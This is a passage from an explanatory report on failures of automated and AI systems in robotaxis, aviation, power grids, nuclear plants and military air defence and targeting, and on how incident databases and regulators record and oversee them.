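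An assistant chief of the Austin school police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Unlike a ticket, which affects one driver, a software update changes every car in the fleet. Waymo could correct 3,067 cars in less than two weeks this way, but the August update had spread the fault just as widely.

### The San Francisco power cut

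On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at the dark junctions and blocked streets until the company suspended its service. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. These figures may be wrong, because HeadTopics is a news aggregator and its article misstates the question that the remote worker answered in Austin.

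Waymo's engineers had planned for dark traffic lights. The cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo said that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the power cut. But in some cases a car first sent a request to a remote worker to confirm what its sensors had detected. So many requests came in at once that the workers fell behind, and cars waited in the road for replies.

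A test with one car at one dark junction would have gone well. The missing claim was that the remote staff could answer the whole fleet during an emergency, when every car would have the same problem at once. The same claim matters to any company where a few people supervise many machines, such as delivery drones or remotely monitored trams. A realistic test would give every vehicle in the fleet the same problem at once and measure how long each one waits for a response.

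Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights were out, and that it would improve its emergency procedures. Giving the cars this information should shorten the queues, but it also removes some human checks. In the Austin case the person gave a wrong answer, and in San Francisco the right answer came too late, so the company has to decide for each kind of question whether asking a person makes the car safer.

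Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the car but do not drive it. Tesla gives its remote operators more control, letting them take over the driving. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, which summarises reporting by the news site Electrek, counts five crashes after operators took over. Most happened at very low speed, such as a collision with a rubbish container at about 1 mph. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can work out how risky the practice is.

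The power cut would barely appear in official crash data, because a car that stops in the wrong place does not have to be reported unless a collision follows. But a stopped car can block a fire engine, and people can die as a result.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation provides the best-known case of a function that became more powerful while its designers kept their old assumptions about people. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the aircraft's nose down when it pointed too high. The original version was meant for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor before it acted, and it could move the horizontal tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time.

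Flight tests then showed that Boeing also needed the function at low speed. The engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed one of the two triggers, so MCAS depended on a single sensor that measures the angle between the nose and the airflow. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing continued to assume, on weak evidence, that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and respond correctly within seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react when a faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, as happened in the accidents. Many airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

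Faulty sensor readings led MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. Before the US regulator cleared it to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once for each event, with less force than the pilots could apply. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator.

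MCAS followed fixed rules and was not trained on data, so many engineers would not call it AI, but the AIID still lists the crashes. The argument for including them, even though a narrower rule would keep the collection tidier, is that MCAS did what people fear from AI systems. It acted automatically on a sensor reading, and the people on board did not understand why. The failure would have been much the same if a neural network had produced the command. With either kind of system, when a function is given more authority, engineers should test again whether people can stop it.

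### Entering a new city

When a robotaxi company enters a new city, it may use the same cars and software, but the weather, road layouts and habits of other drivers are different. Education Week reported in January 2026 that Waymo planned to add Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and to test in cities with colder winters, including Philadelphia and Baltimore.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected that the water might be too deep, and drove into it at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. The cars had therefore had this weakness for up to four years, and the company had learned little about it from driving in drier places.

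Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that might flood while engineers worked on a permanent fix. Koopman had wanted this kind of response for school buses, but it was easier here because a company can better predict where a road may flood than where a bus will stop. The recall report does not explain why the software treated slowing down as enough, so another company could copy the road restrictions but could not learn from the report how to fix the software.

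Restrictions imposed after a failure in one place do not always prevent similar failures elsewhere. HeadTopics reports that in April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to obey a sign closing a ramp. Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving, but they still entered construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. According to the article, there were at least 13 such cases in five weeks, followed by a wider recall.

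A company can also meet new conditions in a city where it already operates. In the autumn of 2026 Tesla moved the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the service would not run later yet because cars might run over pets that are hard to see in the dark. The extension shows that a company can widen its operating conditions gradually and state what it still has to solve.

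Before Waymo carries the public in a new city, people usually drive the streets to map them, then the software drives with a specialist on board, and then the cars carry employees with nobody at the wheel. Tesla tests Cybercabs with steering wheels and test drivers in places where it has no driverless permit. These trials can reveal unfamiliar junctions and local driving habits. They are less likely to include a flood, a large power cut or a full school year, so a company also has to search for hazards that have not yet occurred in that city.

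Government requirements for driverless vehicles vary by place. US federal law does not require approval for each new city if the vehicle meets ordinary safety standards, although Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicle has no steering wheel. California issues separate permits for tests with a driver, tests without one and public service. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, but the state relies heavily on companies' own statements that their vehicles can obey traffic law. Texas also bars its cities from regulating self-driving cars, which is one reason Austin's schools could only ask Waymo to stop.

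Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a federal agency approves the vehicle, and a state authority must then approve the area where it will operate. The second approval gives officials a chance to consider which failures elsewhere could happen on local roads. The US leaves that work mainly to the company.

### The companies' safety comparisons

Waymo answers concerns about individual failures with its overall record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, an article on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz, reports the company's calculation that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.42 per million kilometres instead of 2.34). Waymo also calculated that they had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 95% fewer crashes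 with a serious or fatal injury.

The method deals with some obvious objections. Waymo uses data on human drivers from the areas where its cars operate, adjusts for location and type of road, and counts crashes no matter who was at fault. It also adds an estimate for human crashes that nobody reported to the police. This is reasonable because robotaxi companies have to report crashes that a human driver might not, but the result then depends partly on how accurate the estimate is.

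An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, supports the general finding. The institute studied about 80 million kilometres of Waymo's driverless operation and found 81% fewer injury crashes per kilometre. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a human driver would probably report to the police. The study does not confirm Waymo's latest figures, which use newer data and cover more than five times the distance.

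This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the city streets where they have operated, but weaker evidence about other places. Waymo acknowledges that it rarely snows in the cities it studied and that the comparison does not fully adjust for the time of day. The figures also leave out freeways, where the company's cars entered closed construction lanes. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the companies' data reflect limited operating conditions.

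The figure for the worst crashes is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on so few cases. If a 95% reduction amounts to 55 crashes, the number predicted by Waymo's model was about 58 and the cars had about three. One or two more would change the percentage noticeably. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

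Tesla's comparison has larger omissions. AutoGuide reports that the company claimed no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. The claim leaves out both miles with a safety monitor on board and the Cybercabs with test drivers, which had two crashes with minor injuries in September alone.

Crash rates also leave out failures that by chance do not end in a collision. The 24 passings that Austin had counted by January do not add to the injury figures, and neither do the cars that blocked junctions during the power cut without being hit. Waymo could halve its crash rate without reducing either kind of failure. These failures may be more useful than crashes to a railway or power company that wants to learn from robotaxis, because they were caused by software updates and overloaded staff, which are not specific to cars.

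## What the energy record shows, and why it is thin

The public record of AI failures is much weaker for energy than for road transport. US robotaxi companies have to report their crashes to the government, but the electricity sector has no widespread regulation of AI, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of power transmission and distribution that Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the US Department of Energy. Without a duty for companies to report failures, the public relies mainly on databases that draw on the news.

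Those databases are hard to search for energy cases. Many of the AIID's incidents have no sector label, so anyone searching has to guess which words a journalist used, such as "blackout", "substation" or "power grid". Those words would also match a report about robotaxis that stopped during a power cut, where the AI was in the cars, not the grid, so the number of results would be a poor measure of how often AI fails in a power system.

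### AI as a customer for electricity

The OECD's monitor sorts its entries by industry, but its energy category includes entries in which no AI system controlled any part of the power supply. OECD's *AI Data Centers Cause Power Grid Instability and Blackout Risks in the US*, from August 2025, concerns data centres whose demand strains the grid, especially in Texas. OECD's *AI Data Center Power Surge Threatens US Grid Stability and Consumer Costs*, from May 2026, covers a warning from Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, about the same problem. The monitor's language models classed both as AI hazards.

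Both entries are about AI's demand for electricity. Someone who filters the monitor for energy and sees "AI hazard" could reasonably assume that an AI control program had nearly caused a blackout. They would have to read the explanation under the label to learn that no AI system had malfunctioned.

The labels for individual articles vary too. The 2025 entry contains 12 articles. The models classed seven as AI hazards, one as an AI incident and four as "complementary information", which means background. In the 2026 entry, two newspapers ran the same headline on the same day, and the models classed one article as an AI hazard and the other as background. That entry's summary mentions power fluctuations that had already caused harm, but the explanation below it states that no harm has occurred.

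The 2026 entry also contains a near miss. According to the models' note on one article, several data centres disconnected at almost the same moment and nearly caused a wider grid failure. Generators have to match demand from second to second, so a sudden loss of customers can be as dangerous as a sudden loss of supply. The entry doesn't include a place, date or cause for the event, and the models gave the entry the same overall label as warnings about higher bills.

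Engineers who connect large customers to the grid have good reason to study such events. Stewart and colleagues explain that a data centre's demand depends on its computing work, not on the weather or the time of day, so the usual forecasts do not capture it. But these cases are not evidence of whether an AI system can safely operate a circuit breaker.

### The alarm failure of 2003

The best-known failure of control-room software on a power grid did not involve AI. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The final report of a joint US-Canadian government task force, published in April 2004, describes how an alarm program at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, stopped working shortly after 2.14 p.m. that day. The program was supposed to alert operators when a line failed or carried too much power. It gave no sign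 that it had stopped, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

Between 3.05 and 3.41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and switched off. People at other grid organisations phoned with warnings, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their own screens. The company's computer staff knew that the servers running the alarms had failed, and restarted them without telling the operators or checking with them that the alarms worked again. At the regional coordinator, which should have provided a second view of the grid, an analyst had turned off the automatic trigger for a monitoring program during a repair and forgotten to turn it back on. Soon after 4.05 p.m., the failures spread out of control.

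Safety depended on the operators knowing when their information was out of date, and nobody had made sure they would know. The same gap could be harder to notice with AI, because a forecasting model can keep producing plausible forecasts from old data. Stewart and colleagues describe a "watchdog" that some utilities use to check an AI system's input data and processing time and raise an alert if something looks wrong. The Ohio case suggests the alert should go to the operators as well as the computer staff.

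We know these details because the blackout was enormous and two governments investigated it. If FirstEnergy had trimmed its trees, the alarm program could have failed for just as long without the public hearing about it.

### Why there are so few cases

The best-supported explanation for the thin record is that few AI systems control anything on a power grid, so few have had the chance to fail there. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation because of the danger. Grid operators were still scoping research in 2024, according to *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from ISON, one of their international networks.

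One exception is the utility Entergy Louisiana, which uses AI with smart meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail. Its system reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically. That figure counts only successes, so it does not show how often the system rerouted power when it should not have. Opportunities for failure may also grow quickly, because Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding chips that can run AI models to a platform with more than 13 million connected devices.

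Most of the AI that grid operators use gives advice. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes programs that offer its operators "real-time insights and recommendations". California's grid operator is testing an assistant that helps staff sort through outage reports. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, has experimented with AI and concluded that the technology would take time to reach its potential.

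Limiting AI to giving advice reduces the danger but can hide a failure. If a program underestimates demand on a hot evening and an operator therefore keeps too few generators ready, the records may show only a shortage or an operator's mistake.

Companies may also record AI failures as equipment faults. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US give an invented example. A program analyses data from a power plant's turbine and finds maintenance that the plant could skip. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and so does the reactor. An investigator might find a worn part and never consider the program that had cut the maintenance. The example shows how easily a power company could make this mistake, but it is not evidence that one has.

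The evidence for secrecy is also indirect. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, expect developers to treat some uses of AI as proprietary, and Stewart and colleagues note that data on substations and power plants can affect national security. Both are reasons for companies to say little about how they use AI, and they would apply at least as strongly to failures. But nobody outside the companies can tell how many failures there have been.

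Some failures may not have happened yet because their causes take decades to have an effect. Verma and Williams point out that engineers chose the height of the sea wall and the position of the emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant before construction began, and that both choices made the 2011 accident worse. Researchers now use AI to help design reactor cores and choose materials. An error in that work might not appear in any incident record until long after construction.

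If the record is thin because AI controls little, cases should start to appear as utilities give it more control. But if it is thin because companies mislabel failures or keep them secret, it could stay thin while failures increase. Either way, the small number of public cases is not evidence that AI would run a grid safely.

### What the electricity sector fears

Stewart and colleagues had so few cases to study that they ranked the dangers by judgement. They took a list of ten kinds of attack on machine-learning systems from OWASP, a software security group, and considered what each would do to each use of AI on the grid. They rated the consequences by nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, the danger to life and the cost. They also rated what a utility would risk by doing without AI.

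| Use of AI | Consequences if the AI goes wrong | Consequences of doing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on power lines | Moderate to high | High |
| Controlling the grid autonomously | Highest | Moderate |

By these ratings, utilities have the most to gain from using AI to find faults, because slow repairs prolong outages and a fallen line can start a wildfire. The case for autonomous control is weaker, because a mistake could cut off a whole region and people can still do the job. Stewart and colleagues expect the job to become harder for people as grids grow more complex, and they warn that the same use could deserve a different rating at another utility.

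The ratings cover how severe a failure would be but not how likely it is, which a good incident record could help to estimate. The list also consists mostly of deliberate attacks, while the main transport failures, from Tempe to the school buses, happened without an attacker. Stewart and colleagues separately list operational risks that resemble those failures more closely, such as operators who cannot interpret the AI's decisions, models that no longer fit the grid because conditions have changed, and control systems without a reliable manual override. They do not rank these risks.

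One fear on their list is specific to networks. If many AI systems respond to the same signal in the same way at the same time, they could destabilise the grid's voltage or frequency, even though each response would be harmless alone. The US grid runs at a frequency of 60 cycles per second, and a drop of just 0.2 cycles per second is a major event, so a program that dismissed it as noise would miss an emergency.

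Because failures are rare, it is also harder to train AI to deal with them. A utility that wants to predict transformer failures may have only a dozen examples. Engineers can add simulated ones, but Stewart and colleagues warn that the errors in a simulation can add up to about 10%, and that simulations often leave out unusual cases the researcher did not think of. Operators may need help most in those cases.

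In 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a paper on AI in grid operations. Stewart and colleagues recommend it as a guide to common pitfalls. They also cite a NERC warning that people often assume AI reasons as they do. For example, an engineer knows that a reading of zero may mean a sensor is offline, and might wrongly expect a program to account for this.

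They advise running AI beside human operators for some months without letting it act, then letting it recommend actions for people to approve, and only later letting it act alone. Their example of a standard for that last step is that 99% of its recommendations should have been correct. A program that made a recommendation every five minutes would make 288 a day, so it could meet this standard with about three wrong ones daily. A few months of trials may also include no serious emergency. A utility would therefore need to know which recommendations were wrong, and to test the program on rare events separately.

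### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers and researchers already use AI widely away from the reactor controls. Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, developed a chat assistant with Microsoft, and in April 2026 the US Department of Energy announced that, in a demonstration, an AI tool had drafted a chapter of a reactor licence application. But the three regulators wrote in 2024 that there was "limited experience" with AI in safety and security systems. They list the AI Incident Database as further reading, but the examples in their text are hypothetical.

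The regulators sort uses of AI by how seriously a failure could affect safety and by how much the system does without people. A program that helps engineers design a safety system could cause great harm through an unnoticed error, but people have time to check its work. They may not have time if a program controls the reactor's protection, so either the program has to work or a more robust system has to contain its failure.

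This is difficult to put into a safety case because, according to the regulators, no method exists to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They suggest relying on the design of the whole system, for example by having conventional equipment limit what the AI can do. Suppose a simple protection system fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If the AI makes one dangerous error a year, and each error requires the protection system to act, an accident would happen about once in 10,000 years. With ten errors a year, it would happen about once in 1,000 years. Engineers can therefore avoid trusting the AI to prevent an accident, but they still need some limit on how often it goes wrong. The same applies to the turbine example, because each unexpected shutdown puts another demand on the reactor's protection.

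The regulators also discuss moving an AI system to a new use. For example, a plant operator might want to take cameras and software that detect fires in an ordinary building and use them in a room with safety equipment, or inspect welds in one metal with a model trained on another. In both cases, the regulators advise checking what data the developers used and under what conditions the model works. One regulator's approval does not bind the others, so a company may have to make its case again in each country.

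The Nuclear Energy Agency, an OECD body, recently tried out such an argument before there was an accident to learn from. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes two workshops where regulators, plant operators and technology specialists examined a mock safety case for an imaginary AI system that monitored a plant's live data for anomalies. Participants wanted tight limits to keep the system from working outside the conditions it was trained on, which amounts to an operational design domain. They also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its safety limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers in that case. They concluded that explaining the AI's output would not be enough for the most serious uses, and that justifying such systems technically remained difficult.

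A mock case lets people find weak claims with little effort, but they can find only the weaknesses they think of. McGregor started the AIID to overcome this limit.

Verma and Williams propose an observatory that would collect information about AI across the nuclear industry. It would start with an annual international survey of researchers, plant staff, regulators and students, followed by interviews and workshops. A confidential board might summarise uses that companies would not disclose publicly. The observatory could supply some of the data on AI use that incident databases lack. But the survey would be voluntary, and a list of uses would not show how often people relied on each one.

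### Borrowed lessons and assumptions

Much of this advice comes from other fields or from the nuclear industry's own past. Verma and Williams modelled their observatory on one for gene editing. The three regulators recommend several independent layers of protection, which nuclear engineers have used for decades. Engineers have good reason to keep this practice, but the regulators say only that it is "likely" to remain applicable to AI.

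Stewart and colleagues extend the idea by recommending several AI models of different designs. If two models each miss one fault in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same fault only once in a million. But if both were trained on data that lacked a certain kind of fault, both may miss it every time. The regulators recognise a related danger, that one AI system used at several reactors could fail at all of them for the same reason. In transport, Waymo's software update of August 2025 spread one fault to thousands of cars.

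Stewart and colleagues want AI on the grid to hand control back to operators in complex or uncertain conditions, as an aircraft autopilot does with pilots. They stress that the handover must be smooth. The shuttle crash in Singapore, which followed a handover, is a reason to doubt that this will be easy. Grid operators could also lose the skill to do tasks they leave to AI, a problem that Stewart and colleagues raise. Operators therefore need to practise the manual fallback regularly, with the AI switched off.

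Nuclear News reports that participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise thought the industry's long study of human decisions could help it set expectations for AI. That study may help the industry set the standard an AI's decisions have to meet, but it is less likely to help predict an AI's mistakes, given NERC's warning that AI does not reason as people do. An experienced operator who handles common emergencies well will probably cope with a slightly unusual one, but nobody can assume the same of a model trained on common emergencies.

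The regulators warn that complacency could stop people from being an effective backup to AI. They cite no accident to support this, but Uber's operator in Tempe is a well-documented case. Reactor operators may be a more effective backup than she was, because they work under strict training and supervision. But they are also trained to trust their instruments, which have proved predictable, and they could extend that trust to an AI display in the same control room before it has been shown to be as predictable.

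## What military failures have shown, and what stays secret

In 2003, US air-defence crews trusted an automated display in a way that worries nuclear regulators, and three American and British airmen died. Armed forces have since adopted far more capable software but publish little about its failures, so the 2003 cases remain some of the best public evidence of what can go wrong when a machine picks out a target and a person has only moments to object.

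### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify each object on the radar, partly by how it moves. The crew sees the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends out a coded challenge, called IFF for "identification friend or foe", which equipment on friendly aircraft should answer. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless somebody stops it.

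In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to UK Ministry of Defence findings reported by The Register (2004), the American crew was inexperienced and relied heavily on technology. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, probably because its equipment had lost power, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace.

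The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software waited a second before braking and lost time it needed. Waiting whenever a classification is uncertain is therefore a poor general rule. A designer has to judge which mistake is worse in the new setting and how soon better information will arrive.

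On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 on its way back to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Accounts of the launch differ. The AIID's title for the case includes the phrase "approval to fire", but the defence writer Paul Scharre has written that an officer ordered the crew only to make the launchers ready, and that the system was in automatic mode and launched by itself. If Scharre is right, the officer did not realise that once the launchers were ready, the system would fire without a further decision.

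Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar tracked a US F-16 as if it were a target. The pilot attacked the radar, but nobody was hurt.

### What the reviews found

Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

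From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance. It found that the IFF equipment often failed, that units did not share a good common picture of the sky, and that the Army used a largely automatic procedure and trained crews to trust the software. That procedure might be necessary under a heavy missile attack. But Iraq launched only a few ballistic missiles and its jets never counterattacked, as the Trench Art newsletter article *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* points out. The sky was full of friendly aircraft, and the procedure had not been designed for those conditions.

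The Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot's engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18% and called it unacceptable. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that Patriot appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes 11 engagements, which fits the 18% figure. The board nevertheless called Patriot's performance a "substantial success" because it had stopped the missiles. Dividing the two mistakes by all the allied flights that passed Patriot batteries safely would give a tiny rate. That rate would fairly measure the risk to one flight, but it would not show how often the crews were wrong when they fired.

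The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked for a separate study of the human side, led by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory who had worked on Patriot for many years. Hawley concluded that the Army had automated one task after another without working out what the crew would still have to do. The crew's job had changed from operating a weapon to supervising one, which requires knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong, but the Army had continued to teach them drills. Hawley argued that the Army had treated automation as a reason to accept less expertise in its crews, even though automation increases the expertise they need.

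### The Vincennes

The opposite mistake, disregarding correct data from a system, is just as dangerous. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed that an Iranian fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code.

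*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. Kahn and her colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that Aegis held the correct altitude and code but crew members misread or misreported them. Nobody had to overrule a label that read "airliner". The main displays also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings during a battle.

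A Patriot crew shot down a Tornado after trusting its system's wrong identification, and the *Vincennes* crew shot down an airliner after disregarding its system's correct altitude data. Telling crews to trust automation more, or less, would have prevented one disaster and made the other more likely. Both crews needed a quick way to check the most important fact, such as a second source of identification for the Tornado or an arrow showing that the airliner was climbing.

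Patriot and Aegis followed rules written by engineers rather than learned from data, so investigators could in principle trace each classification to a criterion. They may find that much harder with a neural network.

### AI that recommends targets

Decision-support systems collect information and suggest actions, and a commander decides. The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that, before 2026, an Army corps with Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the 2003 war in Iraq. They also cite a March 2026 Bloomberg report that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the war against Iran and got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

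These reports are good evidence that Maven is widely used and fast. They don't show how often its suggestions are wrong or how often officers reject them. A cell with a hundredth of the staff has fewer people who might notice a mistake. Uber made a similar cut on a smaller scale when it removed the second operator from its test cars.

The Israeli military has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza and search databases of suspected fighters. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender marked people as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence. Kahn and colleagues,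 citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, think the 20-second claim was probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept.

The remedy depends on which account is correct. If officers approved names without checking them, they needed more time and better training. But if commanders knowingly accepted an error rate, the officers were following the rules, and training them would have changed little. An investigator could determine which happened from the system's logs and the commanders' written instructions, but neither is public.

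### Uncrewed boats in trials

Failures of uncrewed vehicles are easier to establish, because people can see the crash. In the US Navy accident of June 2025 that the AIID recorded a year late, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the captain had been thrown into the water and rescued. It also reported that in a later test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck. People familiar with the programmes told Reuters that a mixture of software faults and human error was to blame, but their account is not an official finding.

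The capsizing still suggests that other fields would benefit from checking whether a machine can move on command while people are attached to it or working on it. Factories deal with this hazard by locking off a machine's power during maintenance. A port or a railway that tests uncrewed vehicles could require the same before anyone attaches a tow line.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are prone to automation bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took an online test. The director of a compulsory course had invited 529 cadets, so the response rate was 44.6%. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

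The task resembled a Patriot crew's but was much simpler. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. Each person did five practice rounds and ten real ones.

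| In the five easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested. Whether the source was a person or an AI system made little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training may explain these results, but say they can't prove it.

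Other explanations are possible. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, whereas the public got 52%, about what they would score by guessing. Someone who can do the task has less reason to accept advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets took it three years later.

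The finding on algorithm aversion looks weaker. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets reject correct advice as often as the public does, and say they analysed cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516 trials, so it seems to cover nearly all of these, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

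The test also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. FirstEnergy's operators made this kind of error in 2003. The study's results are encouraging, but they come from cadets at a keyboard with no lives at stake, and may not hold under the pressure a Patriot crew faces during an attack.

The cadets' respect for testing is sensible only if they hear accurate accounts of the tests. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to trust a system that had repeatedly gone wrong on the test range.

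### What reaches the public databases

The AIID lists the Tornado as incident 444, with three reports, and the F/A-18 as incident 445, with four. It files The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under both. The title of the Tornado entry attributes the missile to the US Air Force, although Patriot belongs to the Army. This small error could mislead anyone who searches by operator.

The OECD's monitor files military policy as an AI hazard, as it does forecasts and lobbying. Its entry *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy for Military Dominance* covers a US government announcement and lists death among the types of harm, although no deaths had occurred. Because so few real military failures appear in the news, such entries could easily distort a count of them.

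Civilian reporting laws will add little to what is known about military failures. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. A company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a railway would still have duties under the Act for the railway version. But if the army's version failed, Article 73 would not require anyone to tell the railway.

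### Reporting inside the Pentagon

In November 2023, the Pentagon announced its own repository of AI failures. It listed the repository among about 70 aids to responsible AI and promised that staff could use past failures to improve future systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong*. The repository was not yet open, and in the meantime the Pentagon directed staff to the public AI Incident Database.

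It is unclear whether the repository ever opened, but it has apparently not become a general reporting system. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein wrote in June that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents.

Congress may now create one for the Pentagon. A subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, from May 2026, counts four kinds of event as an AI incident:

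- an AI system causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- it operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- it seriously degrades performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions;
- it behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The last of these covers near misses, which most civilian laws leave out. The F-16's encounter with the Patriot radar would probably qualify if lawyers accepted Patriot as AI.

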